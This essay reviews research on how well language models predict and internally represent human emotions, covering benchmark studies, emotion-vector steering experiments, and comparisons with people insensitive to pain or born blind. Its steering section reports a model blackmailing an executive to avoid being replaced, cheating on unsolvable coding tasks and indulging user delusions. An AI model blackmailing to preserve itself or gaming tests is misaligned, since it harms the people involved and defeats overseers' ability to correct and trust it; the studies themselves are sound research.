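Gandhi and colleagues asked people to judge someone else's feelings, which observers can get wrong. Tak and Gratch therefore used 1,200 short accounts of real events. The writers had rated their own events on 21 appraisals, such as how much the event mattered to their goals, and five readers had rated each event from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's ratings of how much the event mattered to the writer's goals scored 0.67 against the average reader but only 0.43 against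 the writer. GPT-4 agreed more with the readers than with the writers on 20 of the 21 appraisals.

However, the readers had much the same difficulty. On the question about goals, the average reader's agreement with the writer was 0.47, only slightly better than GPT-4's. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accounts averaged only about 20 words. Much of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the writers is probably due to what the writers left out.

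Sun and colleagues collected longer accounts, of about 95 words, from 1,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI chatbot interviewed the narrators and assembled the accounts from their answers. The narrators also explained what the event had meant to them, rated 22 appraisals and chose any number of emotions from a list. For half of the accounts, five observers each did the same from the narrative alone. Six models then tried to predict the narrators' answers. These are some of the results:

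| | Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | Match on negative emotions (higher is better) | Match on positive emotions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.564 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.639 | 0.490 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.630 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.450 |

The two leading models predicted the narrators' appraisals and negative emotions better than the observers did. They did worse than the observers on positive emotions, often missing hope, gratitude and inspiration, but this result depends on how the scores are combined. The table averages the scores of individual stories. When Sun and colleagues instead pooled the answers from all the stories, Claude scored slightly higher than the observers on positive emotions too, at 0.535 against 0.525.

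The comparison also favors the models somewhat, because each observer's quirks add error to that person's score, and a model that gives typical answers avoids this error. Even so, the models were predicting the narrators' own reports, which did not exist before the study. This is good evidence that a model trained mostly on text can predict reactions about as well as a stranger who reads the same account.

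One thing the models lack is information about the individual. They predicted appraisals better when they had the narrator's own explanation of what the event meant. Most did worse when they used explanations they had generated themselves, and GPT-5.2's score on negative emotions fell by 0.10. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotions.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI companion estimated people's feelings in daily life. Over two weeks and 1,093 sessions, 19 people told the companion about events in their lives and rated their own feelings. The companion's estimates matched their ratings more closely for valence and dominance (how in control a person feels) than for arousal. How well people felt understood had little to do with how accurate the estimates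 were. They felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings, so a user's sense of being understood is weak evidence that a model's estimates are accurate.

Models also predicted arousal less well in studies of single words and pictures. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had GPT-4o and four smaller models repeat older rating experiments. For English words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human averages at about 0.9 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear, disgust and valence, but at 0.79 for arousal. Since arousal has a lot to do with the state of the body, this might mean that text contains less information about the body than about whether things are good or bad. But people may also agree less with each other about arousal, which would limit how well any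 model could predict their ratings. Ogg and colleagues don't report how well people agreed, so we can't use their results to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Emotions that are too tidy

A correlation of 0.9 with the average person doesn't measure how much people differ. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 participants, and in every comparison the ratings varied less than people's did. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) shows a similar pattern in models' concepts of emotions.

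The study used 270 everyday situations, divided among 15 emotions. It asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine having recently been in a situation and felt a particular emotion, such as guilt. They then rated the situation on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. These ratings make each situation a point in a 17-dimensional space and each emotion a cloud of about 18 points.

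The models' ratings for each emotion formed tighter clusters than people's, and the clusters were further apart. A simple classifier that identified the emotion from the ratings alone scored between 0.63 and 0.80 out of 1 for the models, but only 0.26 for people. The models rated different cases of guilt much more alike than people did. For people, guilt about forgetting a birthday may have little in common with guilt about earning more than a sibling. The models also resembled each other more than random groups of people did, and the frontier models in the study had the most distinct clusters.

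Some of the untidiness in the human data is noise, since each situation had fewer than four human ratings on average. But the difference between models and people remained after the researchers controlled for sampling noise. People also differed from each other in consistent ways, and the differences in one half of their situations largely reappeared in the other half. Naming the emotion in the question explains only part of the result, because the models were still tidier than people when the question didn't name it.

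Barrett considers this kind of variation essential to emotion. The models seem to have learned something closer to the typical case of each emotion, which is enough to predict an average well but helps little in predicting who will disagree. Sun and colleagues tested whether four models could predict which appraisals the five observers would disagree about. The correlation between a model's variation and the observers' disagreement ranged from −0.06 to 0.20. Describing each observer's age, background and personality to the model didn't reliably help.

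### Cultural norms of expression

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a case where models are not good at predicting cultural norms of emotion. If text conveys culture better than it conveys drives, models should predict these norms well, especially for Americans, who have written so much of the training text.

They relied on an earlier study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some of the emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, are socially engaging: they tie people together. Others, such as pride and anger, are disengaging and assert the individual. The Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans did the reverse.

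Bhattacharyya and colleagues had six models answer the same questions while playing a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile. In every role, all six expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, which matched the Latin Americans' answers but not the European Americans'.

They also used much less of the rating scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of categories,

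N = exp(−Σ p × ln p),

where p is the share of answers at each of the six points on the scale. Someone who always gives the same answer gets 1, and someone who uses all six points equally gets 6. The Americans in the human study averaged 4.9, and the models playing Americans averaged 2.8. Making the models' sampling more random did not consistently bring them closer to people.

Some errors depended on the language or format of the question. For the Mexican and Chilean roles, questions in English gave better results than questions in Spanish. In the rating task, only two of the six models correctly rated Latin Americans as the more expressive group overall. When the researchers asked directly which group would express an emotion more strongly, those two answered incorrectly and the other four answered correctly. The error about European Americans mostly persisted when the format changed. Five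 of the six models still favored an engaging emotion over a disengaging one when asked to choose directly between them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that post-training may push models towards warmth. Alternatively, the models may predict the emotions Americans approve of instead of the ones they express, a mistake they could easily learn from text that praises friendliness. The study included no base models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also compared fairly old models with a single human study. Still, it shows that training on plenty of text about a culture doesn't guarantee that a model will accurately predict how its members react.

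### What comes to mind unprompted

The questions in all of these tests draw attention to feelings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examines what happens when the question doesn't, by repeating two experiments in which people see an abstract word and list whatever properties, situations or associations come to mind. For "art", someone might list a colorful painting, a feeling of awe, a favorite concert and creativity.

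In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models for four properties of each of 293 nouns, and repeated this ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: perception and movement, internal states and emotions, social content, and associations with other words. For each category, they calculated its share of each tested model's answers for every noun, correlated those shares with people's across all the nouns, and averaged the four correlations. The second experiment used 236 abstract words, five properties per word and a different set of categories.

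They also ran a third experiment, in which models rated 751 nouns directly. The models had to say from 1 to 7 how far they related each noun to 14 things, including emotion, morality, color and time. The results were very different:

| Task | Best model | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
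| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 or 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Rating words directly | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

Two cells have two values because the study's main text and appendices report different figures. If we use the lower figure for how closely people's ratings agree, the best model's ratings are practically as close to people's as one group of people's ratings are to another's.

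When the models listed properties, they gave too many verbal associations and too few internal states and emotions. They included about the right amount of perceptual and social content overall, but attached it to different words than people did. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger size didn't help, as Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B did best in the first experiment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came 17th.

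Using a model to sort the answers doesn't explain the gap. The model agreed with an expert about 67 percent of the time, somewhat less than the 77 percent agreement between two human coders in the original study. But when Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. Abstract words, which they suggest as a cause, don't fully explain the gap either. The best model did better on concrete words, reaching 0.53, but this is still far below people's agreement of more than 0.9.

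Models rate the emotional content of words well but seldom mention it when asked to list a word's properties. A rating question specifies emotion, so the model only has to place a word like "betrayal" on a scale, and text contains plenty of evidence for where it belongs. A request for properties leaves open what to mention. A person may think of a particular betrayal or a tightness in the chest before any synonym, but people rarely write down the first things that occur to them. A model produces what is likely to follow such a request, and text that lists a word's properties is probably more like a dictionary entry than a personal account.

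On this explanation, the models have the information but don't use it as people would. In support of this, Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two Gemma models that track several of the rated dimensions. The difference matters for values because much of what people do depends on what they notice without being asked. For example, someone who doesn't notice that a joke has hurt a colleague won't apologize, even if they would have realized it when asked.

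The size of the gap needs some care, though. The figures for people compare the averages of two whole groups, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individuals. If r is the typical correlation between two people and R is the correlation between two groups of N people, then the standard formula is

R = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

In the second experiment, R was 0.91 and N was about 30, which gives r ≈ 0.25. One person's list would then correlate with the group average at roughly √(0.25 × 0.91) ≈ 0.48. The best model's 0.33 or 0.36 is lower, but this gap is much smaller than the gap to 0.91.

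For the ratings, N was about 24, and the same calculation puts a single person's correlation with the group at only 0.32 to 0.47, depending on which figure for R is correct. The best model reached 0.76. A good model is therefore much better than a typical member of the group at predicting the group's ratings, but somewhat worse at predicting what the group mentions unprompted. The two tasks still differ after the correction, though the gap is smaller.

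### Memorized answers and missing base models

Some of the high scores may come from memorization. The English word ratings that Ogg and colleagues used were published in 1999 for valence and arousal and in 2007 for the five emotions, so a model may have been trained on the ratings it was supposed to predict. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models had learned the items and scoring rules of four widely used psychological questionnaires. To avoid this problem, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the training data when it is publicly available, or collecting new ratings for new words.

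The correlations of about 0.9 for words are therefore the least trustworthy results here. Memorized answers can't explain the results of Gandhi and colleagues or of Sun and colleagues, who used new stories and new human answers. The models had no doubt read many similar stories, but that is consistent with the view of pretraining's defenders, who say models learn from such stories.

Nearly all of these studies tested assistants, which is a bigger problem for conclusions about pretraining. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to the answers people gave. Base models predicted these answers better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard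 deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept improving.

These experiments cover much more than emotion, so the result may not hold exactly for emotion alone. But it suggests that tests of assistants tend to underestimate what models learn about human reactions from pretraining. Binz and colleagues also found that information about a participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores, made almost no difference to the predictions. Base models therefore have difficulty predicting individuals, as assistants do.

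The tidiness of models' emotion ratings seems to come from two stages of training. *Too Categorical to be Human* followed one small model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. Right after pretraining, its ratings already varied too little within each emotion, but different emotions were less distinct than they are for people. The emotions became much more distinct after midtraining, a later stage that uses text with a lot of reasoning. Post-training then changed little. Other models may develop differently. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made the emotion categories inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more distinct, while in a Gemma model the categories were more distinct in the base version.

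Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' reliance on verbal associations to training on next-token prediction, and doubt that more text will close the gap. But all 21 models they tested had undergone post-training, which rewards clear and informative answers and may therefore favor definitions over feelings. Researchers could test this better by giving a base model the start of a volunteer's list about "betrayal" and seeing whether it continues with synonyms or with personal associations, such as the volunteer's sister.

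## Whether emotion representations do any work inside a model

A model might predict very well what people feel but use this knowledge only to answer questions about feelings. To find out whether its representations of emotion affect anything else it does, researchers have to find them inside the network, change them and see whether the model's behavior changes.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained assistant from 2025. They conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion causes it to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They don't claim that it feels anything.

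### Finding a vector for "desperate"

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the direction in this space that corresponds to each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless":

1. They had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all. One topic was a neighbor who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting.
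2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from the average for each one:

vector for "desperate" = average activation in desperate stories − average activation across all 171 emotions

4. They removed the directions that vary most in emotionally neutral text, since these have little to do with emotion.

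The vectors respond to what a situation means. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

The 171 vectors differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, positions along this direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81. Positions along the next main direction correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect much simpler models of word meaning to show a similar structure. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the vectors have any effect inside the model.

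### Detecting that something matters

Freire, Tan and Emmons had found a cruder version of the valence axis three years earlier, in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023). They used pairs of statements, such as "I bought a new toothbrush. The bristles felt soft" and a version in which the bristles hurt the buyer's gums. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 turned the pairs into lists of numbers, and the researchers kept only the direction along which the lists varied most. They used human judgments only to decide which end of it meant "more pleasant". This direction picked the more pleasant statement 73.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. An older model, BERT-large, scored 74.6 percent after training on the whole set of human judgments.

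So a rough scale of human wellbeing was already prominent in a model that nobody had trained to judge wellbeing. The result depended on comparing statements in pairs, since the best score for statements processed one at a time was 68.4 percent. Freire and colleagues didn't test whether the direction influenced the model's behavior.

A more recent paper, *Whether, Not Which*, tests separately whether models detect that a text is emotional and whether they identify the emotion. A clinical psychologist wrote 96 vignettes for it without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn. In three base models and their post-trained versions, a simple classifier that read the activations separated these vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly, usually within the first third of the network. It gave equally detailed neutral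 stories an average probability of only 0.04 of being emotional, so it wasn't just responding to vivid writing. Telling eight emotions apart was harder. Scores were 1 to 7 percent lower than for texts that contained emotion words, and the smallest models had the largest drops.

In another test, copying activations from a text about rage into a model reading about grief helped the model answer "grief". If the copied activations had mainly represented rage, they should have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They seem to have carried a more general signal that the text was emotionally significant. There were only 17 pairs of this kind, so this interpretation needs a larger test.

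Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, released a larger set of such vignettes and argued that earlier studies, including Anthropic's, may have found representations of emotion words instead of emotions. The worry is fair for many studies, but Anthropic's instructions banned the words. A better objection is that Claude's stories may show only typical cases of each emotion, since models' ratings of emotions are tidier than people's and their fiction may be too.

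A general signal that something matters seems similar to the crude detectors in Byrnes's steering subsystem, though in his theory those detectors are inborn. A base model learns its detector from the same text as everything else, because detecting that a passage is emotional helps to predict the next words.

### Changing the vector and watching the behavior

The most important experiments in Anthropic's study use steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it runs. If a representation doesn't affect the model's behavior, steering with it should change little.

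Sofroniew and colleagues first measured Claude's preferences by asking it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

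They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a lead of d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An activity that won half its comparisons against an equally rated one would win about 77 percent of them after steering with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent after steering with the "hostile" vector. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation between the vector and the scores (r = 0.85).

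This shows that the vectors can change choices, but not that they work like pleasure. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" may have much the same effect as rewriting the option to say the formatting will be blissful. A person can also judge one option better than another without feeling anything about either.

The effects on misaligned behavior (behavior that goes against developers' intentions) are harder to explain this way. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that a new system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Mild steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and equally mild steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards "desperate" also made Claude much more likely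 to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Steering towards "loving" made it more inclined to go along with users' delusions, while steering away from "loving" made it harsher.

When the "desperate" vector increased cheating, the model's written reasoning sometimes showed no visible emotion. The vector therefore affected the model's behavior as well as how emotional it sounded. An emotion's pleasantness matters less than one might expect, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. At high strength, the "angry" vector made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

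Steering can exaggerate how much a representation normally matters. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of this evidence, describes a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction tracking how much a model prefers a task. Adding this direction could make one model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger model. Anthropic's evidence for a normal role is somewhat better, because "desperate" was also more active without steering on the versions of the scenario that led to the most blackmail, though there were only six versions.

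### What comes from pretraining

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the emotion vectors from the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its base version, because studying the post-trained model alone can't show where the vectors came from. They compared the vectors' activity just before the assistant's reply and found a correlation between the two versions of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. This comparison assumes that each vector represents the same thing in both versions.

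Post-training made the model's representations of "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" more active, and those of "playful", "exuberant", "spiteful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The shift was similar whether or not the prompt was challenging. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version gave a flattered reply, while the post-trained version replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The two versions mostly preferred the same activities, but the post-trained one had a weaker preference for harmful and unsafe tasks.

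Studies of open models give more direct evidence. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Google's base model Gemma 2 27B. The main axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), tested three sizes of the same model and found valence correlations between 0.71 and 0.78. Post-training barely changed the structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two other open models.

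Much of this structure exists before the network processes any text. In base Gemma 2 27B, the fixed list of numbers stored for each token already had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, but only 0.18 with arousal. So valence depends largely on which words a text uses, while the model infers arousal mostly from context.

Emotion vectors can also affect what base models write. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine small models, including GPT-2, a base model with 124 million parameters. As Jeong strengthened the "calm" vector, a separate classifier's probability of anger in GPT-2's text fell from 0.945 to 0.041.

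The vectors for "happy" and "sad" point in opposite directions in Claude, but they didn't in any of Jeong's models. This may be because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text rather than the average for all emotions. That leaves whatever emotional passages have in common in every vector, which makes "happy" and "sad" look alike.

Together, these studies make it very likely that pretraining supplies the representations and some of their influence on what a model writes. It is less clear that pretraining produces the effects on blackmail and cheating, because researchers found them in a model that had learned to act as one particular character. No one has shown comparable effects in a base model, which has no fixed character and will continue a calm person's story as readily as a desperate one's.

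### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude and didn't find one. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's emotion vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text. They could represent a user's panic during the user's message, then calm as the assistant began its reply.

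The model used one set of emotion vectors for whoever was speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the other party. It used the same two sets for users, assistants and fictional characters, so the assistant had no emotion vectors of its own. Human brains may also share representations between oneself and others, since Byrnes thinks people read a friend's misery with predictors trained on their own feelings. But the person had those feelings first, whereas a base model learns about everyone's emotions from the outside.

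The researchers also looked for a hidden, lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker had an emotion but concealed it or had no occasion to show it, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions it was. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

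A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss. A transformer also doesn't need a lasting state, because it can use earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. If a user has said that their marriage is going badly, the later layers still reflect this when the user describes a big anniversary party. The effect lasts only while the text is available. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) points out that the activations reset when the conversation ends.

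Brains can maintain an emotional state in a different way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites a hypothalamus experiment in which stimulating neurons in one pattern sustained an emotional state, while the effects of other patterns faded. No one has shown anything like this in a language model.

Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last long enough to shape a whole episode. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think Claude's functional emotions don't qualify as emotions because they lack such changes. They argue that Claude's vectors only change which words are likely, as any other feature of the context would. They may be right about attention, but Anthropic's study didn't measure it. Their description also seems too weak for a vector that makes a model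 threaten someone or abandon an honest solution.

Another objection is that human emotions lack the consistent neural signatures that the vectors seem to have. But each vector is an average over 1,200 stories. Averaging would produce a single "fear" vector even if Claude represented every case of fear differently, so the vector's existence doesn't show how uniformly Claude represents fear.

### Comparison with hunger

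Hunger lasts until an animal eats. It also depends on a bodily variable, shapes what the animal learns to seek, and helps keep the animal alive. Emotion vectors would need to share these last three features to count as drives.

Food tastes better to a hungry person than to a full one because the brain's response depends on how much the body needs it. Researchers have built artificial agents that regulate simulated bodily variables, but no one has found a regulated variable behind a language model's emotion vectors. Hollowell mentions a study that found a direction for pain in 25 models. That direction distinguishes sentences about pain from other sentences, which is different from registering damage to oneself.

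The closest case in Anthropic's study comes from a long programming session, where the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and needed to be efficient. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* treats this as an emotion guiding the model towards a useful response. However, this was a single transcript, and no one tested whether the vector caused the efficiency. A person told about the same limit would also hurry, without having any drive to conserve tokens.

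It's also unknown whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as someone takes a painkiller for a headache. Williams finds no test of this in the main studies. In the closest experiment, Ren and colleagues let models end a conversation at any point. Models were more likely to leave the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. But they might have left because they judged those conversations inappropriate. The strength of the effect also varied widely between models.

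A reward signal can drive learning in both animals and language models. When an animal eats after a long fast, the reward changes its brain so that it looks for food in the same place again. During a model's reinforcement learning, one external program calculates the reward and another adjusts the parameters. This works even if nothing inside the model registers the outcome as good or bad.

Models do seem to represent how well things are going. Williams describes a study by Han and colleagues, who trained a small model to navigate a maze of emojis, some of which earned a reward and some a penalty. In the trained model, reaching a penalty activated one end of an axis that also affected self-doubt, refusals and gloomy wording in unrelated tasks. Steering along this axis had the same effects in a model that had not been trained on the maze, so the training appears to have used an axis that already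 existed.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and identifies "dopamine neurons" in language models. In animals, dopamine neurons signal the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, this is

error = reward + expected future reward now − expected future reward a moment ago.

Some units in language models predict this quantity at each step of the models' reasoning. In animals, the signal also changes what they do next time. No one has shown that Han's axis, the emotion vectors or these units cause a model to learn, either by changing its parameters or by changing its strategy later in the same conversation. Researchers could easily test the second possibility by letting a model try two equally good strategies, steering it towards "miserable" during one of them, and seeing which it chooses afterwards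 without steering.

Disgust and pain help people survive. Disgust keeps them away from things that would make them ill, and people who feel no pain tend to injure themselves. No emotion vector protects a model in this way. In one of the blackmail scenarios, the "desperate" vector was particularly active while the assistant, whose capabilities were about to be restricted, weighed its options and planned the blackmail. This doesn't show that the vector serves to protect the model, because fiction is full of characters who become desperate when threatened, and a model that had learned only to continue such stories would behave similarly.

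The assistant's attitude to being replaced also depends on its training. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The post-trained version answered that the idea was unsettling, and its "brooding" vector was much more active. Different post-training could presumably make the assistant cheerful about being retired without harming the model, whereas an animal that became cheerful about starving would soon die.

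## What people know about feelings they have never had

People born unable to feel pain learn about it partly as a language model does, from what others say. They get hungry, grieve and want company like anyone else, but they lack one innate drive. People blind from birth are in a similar position with color, although sight is a sense and not a drive. Both groups show how far language can make up for never having felt or seen something. Psychopathy is a less clear case but bears more directly on values, because people with psychopathic traits grow up hearing the same moral talk as everyone else and seem to care less about other people.

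### Pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is very rare. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* reports that fewer than 30 people worldwide have one genetic form of it. They can sense touch, heat and vibration, but neither a root canal nor a blow to the head with a baseball bat hurts them.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked people with congenital insensitivity to pain and a control group to judge other people's pain. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from the controls', and they were about as likely as the controls to see pain in a facial expression. But when both groups watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, the patients rated the events as less painful, varied more in their ratings, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

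One explanation is that everyone has heard how much it hurts to shut a finger in a car door, so the patients already know the answer. A clip of an injury with no scream doesn't supply an answer, and someone who has never felt pain has little else to judge by. If this is right, people learn about the cases that others discuss and judge the rest less accurately. Another possible explanation is that seeing an injury reminds viewers of their own past pain more than a description does, which would raise the controls' ratings for the clips only. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing injuries that hardly anyone has written about.

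The patients' ratings of other people's pain were strongly related to their emotional empathy, whereas the controls' ratings were not. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who have never felt pain can still recognize it and feel for someone in pain, but may greatly underestimate that pain unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

A 2009 brain-imaging study fits this conclusion. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how Danziger and two colleagues scanned 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 controls while they watched videos of injuries and pained faces. In both groups, the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers associate with pain. The patients' responses suggest that simulation by the observer's own pain circuits can't fully explain why these regions respond to someone else's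 injury, as many had assumed it could. Danziger's team suggests that the regions register how distressing the scene is, since they also respond to grief and social exclusion, which the patients had presumably experienced.

The scans also showed some differences between patients and controls. Controls became more physically aroused when these regions were more active, but patients did not. Empathy scores correlated with activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients. The patients seem to have reached a similar judgment in a different way, using feelings they did have.

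So the patients are far from indifferent to injuries. *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) also describes them as distressed by images of bodily damage. But they may not protect themselves well. The geneticist Geoffrey Woods told Scientific American that children with the condition have lots of bruises, cuts and scalds. One boy in Pakistan, who entertained people by sticking knives in his arms, died jumping off a roof before Woods could examine him. These are anecdotes about children, who take risks even when they can feel pain. Still, the boy had surely heard that jumping off a roof was dangerous, but he had never felt the pain that makes most children believe it.

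### Color and appearance

Blind people can learn more about color than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that yellow was a texture. But Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom the psychologists Landau and Gleitman studied, knew that people can perceive color only with their eyes, that her dog was golden, and that milk was white.

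In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) looked for the limits of what blind people know about how animals look. They gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. For each pair of animals, they calculated how often people in each group put the two in the same pile, then correlated the groups' results. They also asked the sighted people to describe their piles and scored how easily each kind of feature could be put into words, with higher scores when people used fewer words and agreed on them.

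| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on color, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. This suggests that they don't mainly remember descriptions such as "elephants are gray". Kim and colleagues argue that they instead infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

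The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred how an animal looks from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all the sighted participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have skin, while between 30 and 50 percent of the blind participants said that these animals have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than observation. Most of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, whereas 75 percent of the sighted participants said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

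A simpler explanation for the poor results on color is that people rarely mention the colors of animals. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied with *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, the blind participants heard too little about animal colors to learn them, so the results don't show a failure to learn from descriptions. A third possible explanation, which Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out, is Locke's. Blind people know shapes by touch, so "round" means much the same to them as to anyone else, but they have no such experience to attach to "gray".

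Blind people understand how color works, even if they don't know every animal's color. In a later study from Bedny's laboratory, researchers described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and asked how likely another one was to be the same color. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted people gave the same answers. Nobody could have memorized these answers, since the objects didn't exist. So people can learn something from talk that is general enough to apply to new cases, and the problem with filmed injuries doesn't extend to every case that nobody has described. It probably helps that there are reasons why a kind of object comes in one color or many, and that people discuss those reasons. Blind people have no similar explanation from which to infer that hippos have no fur.

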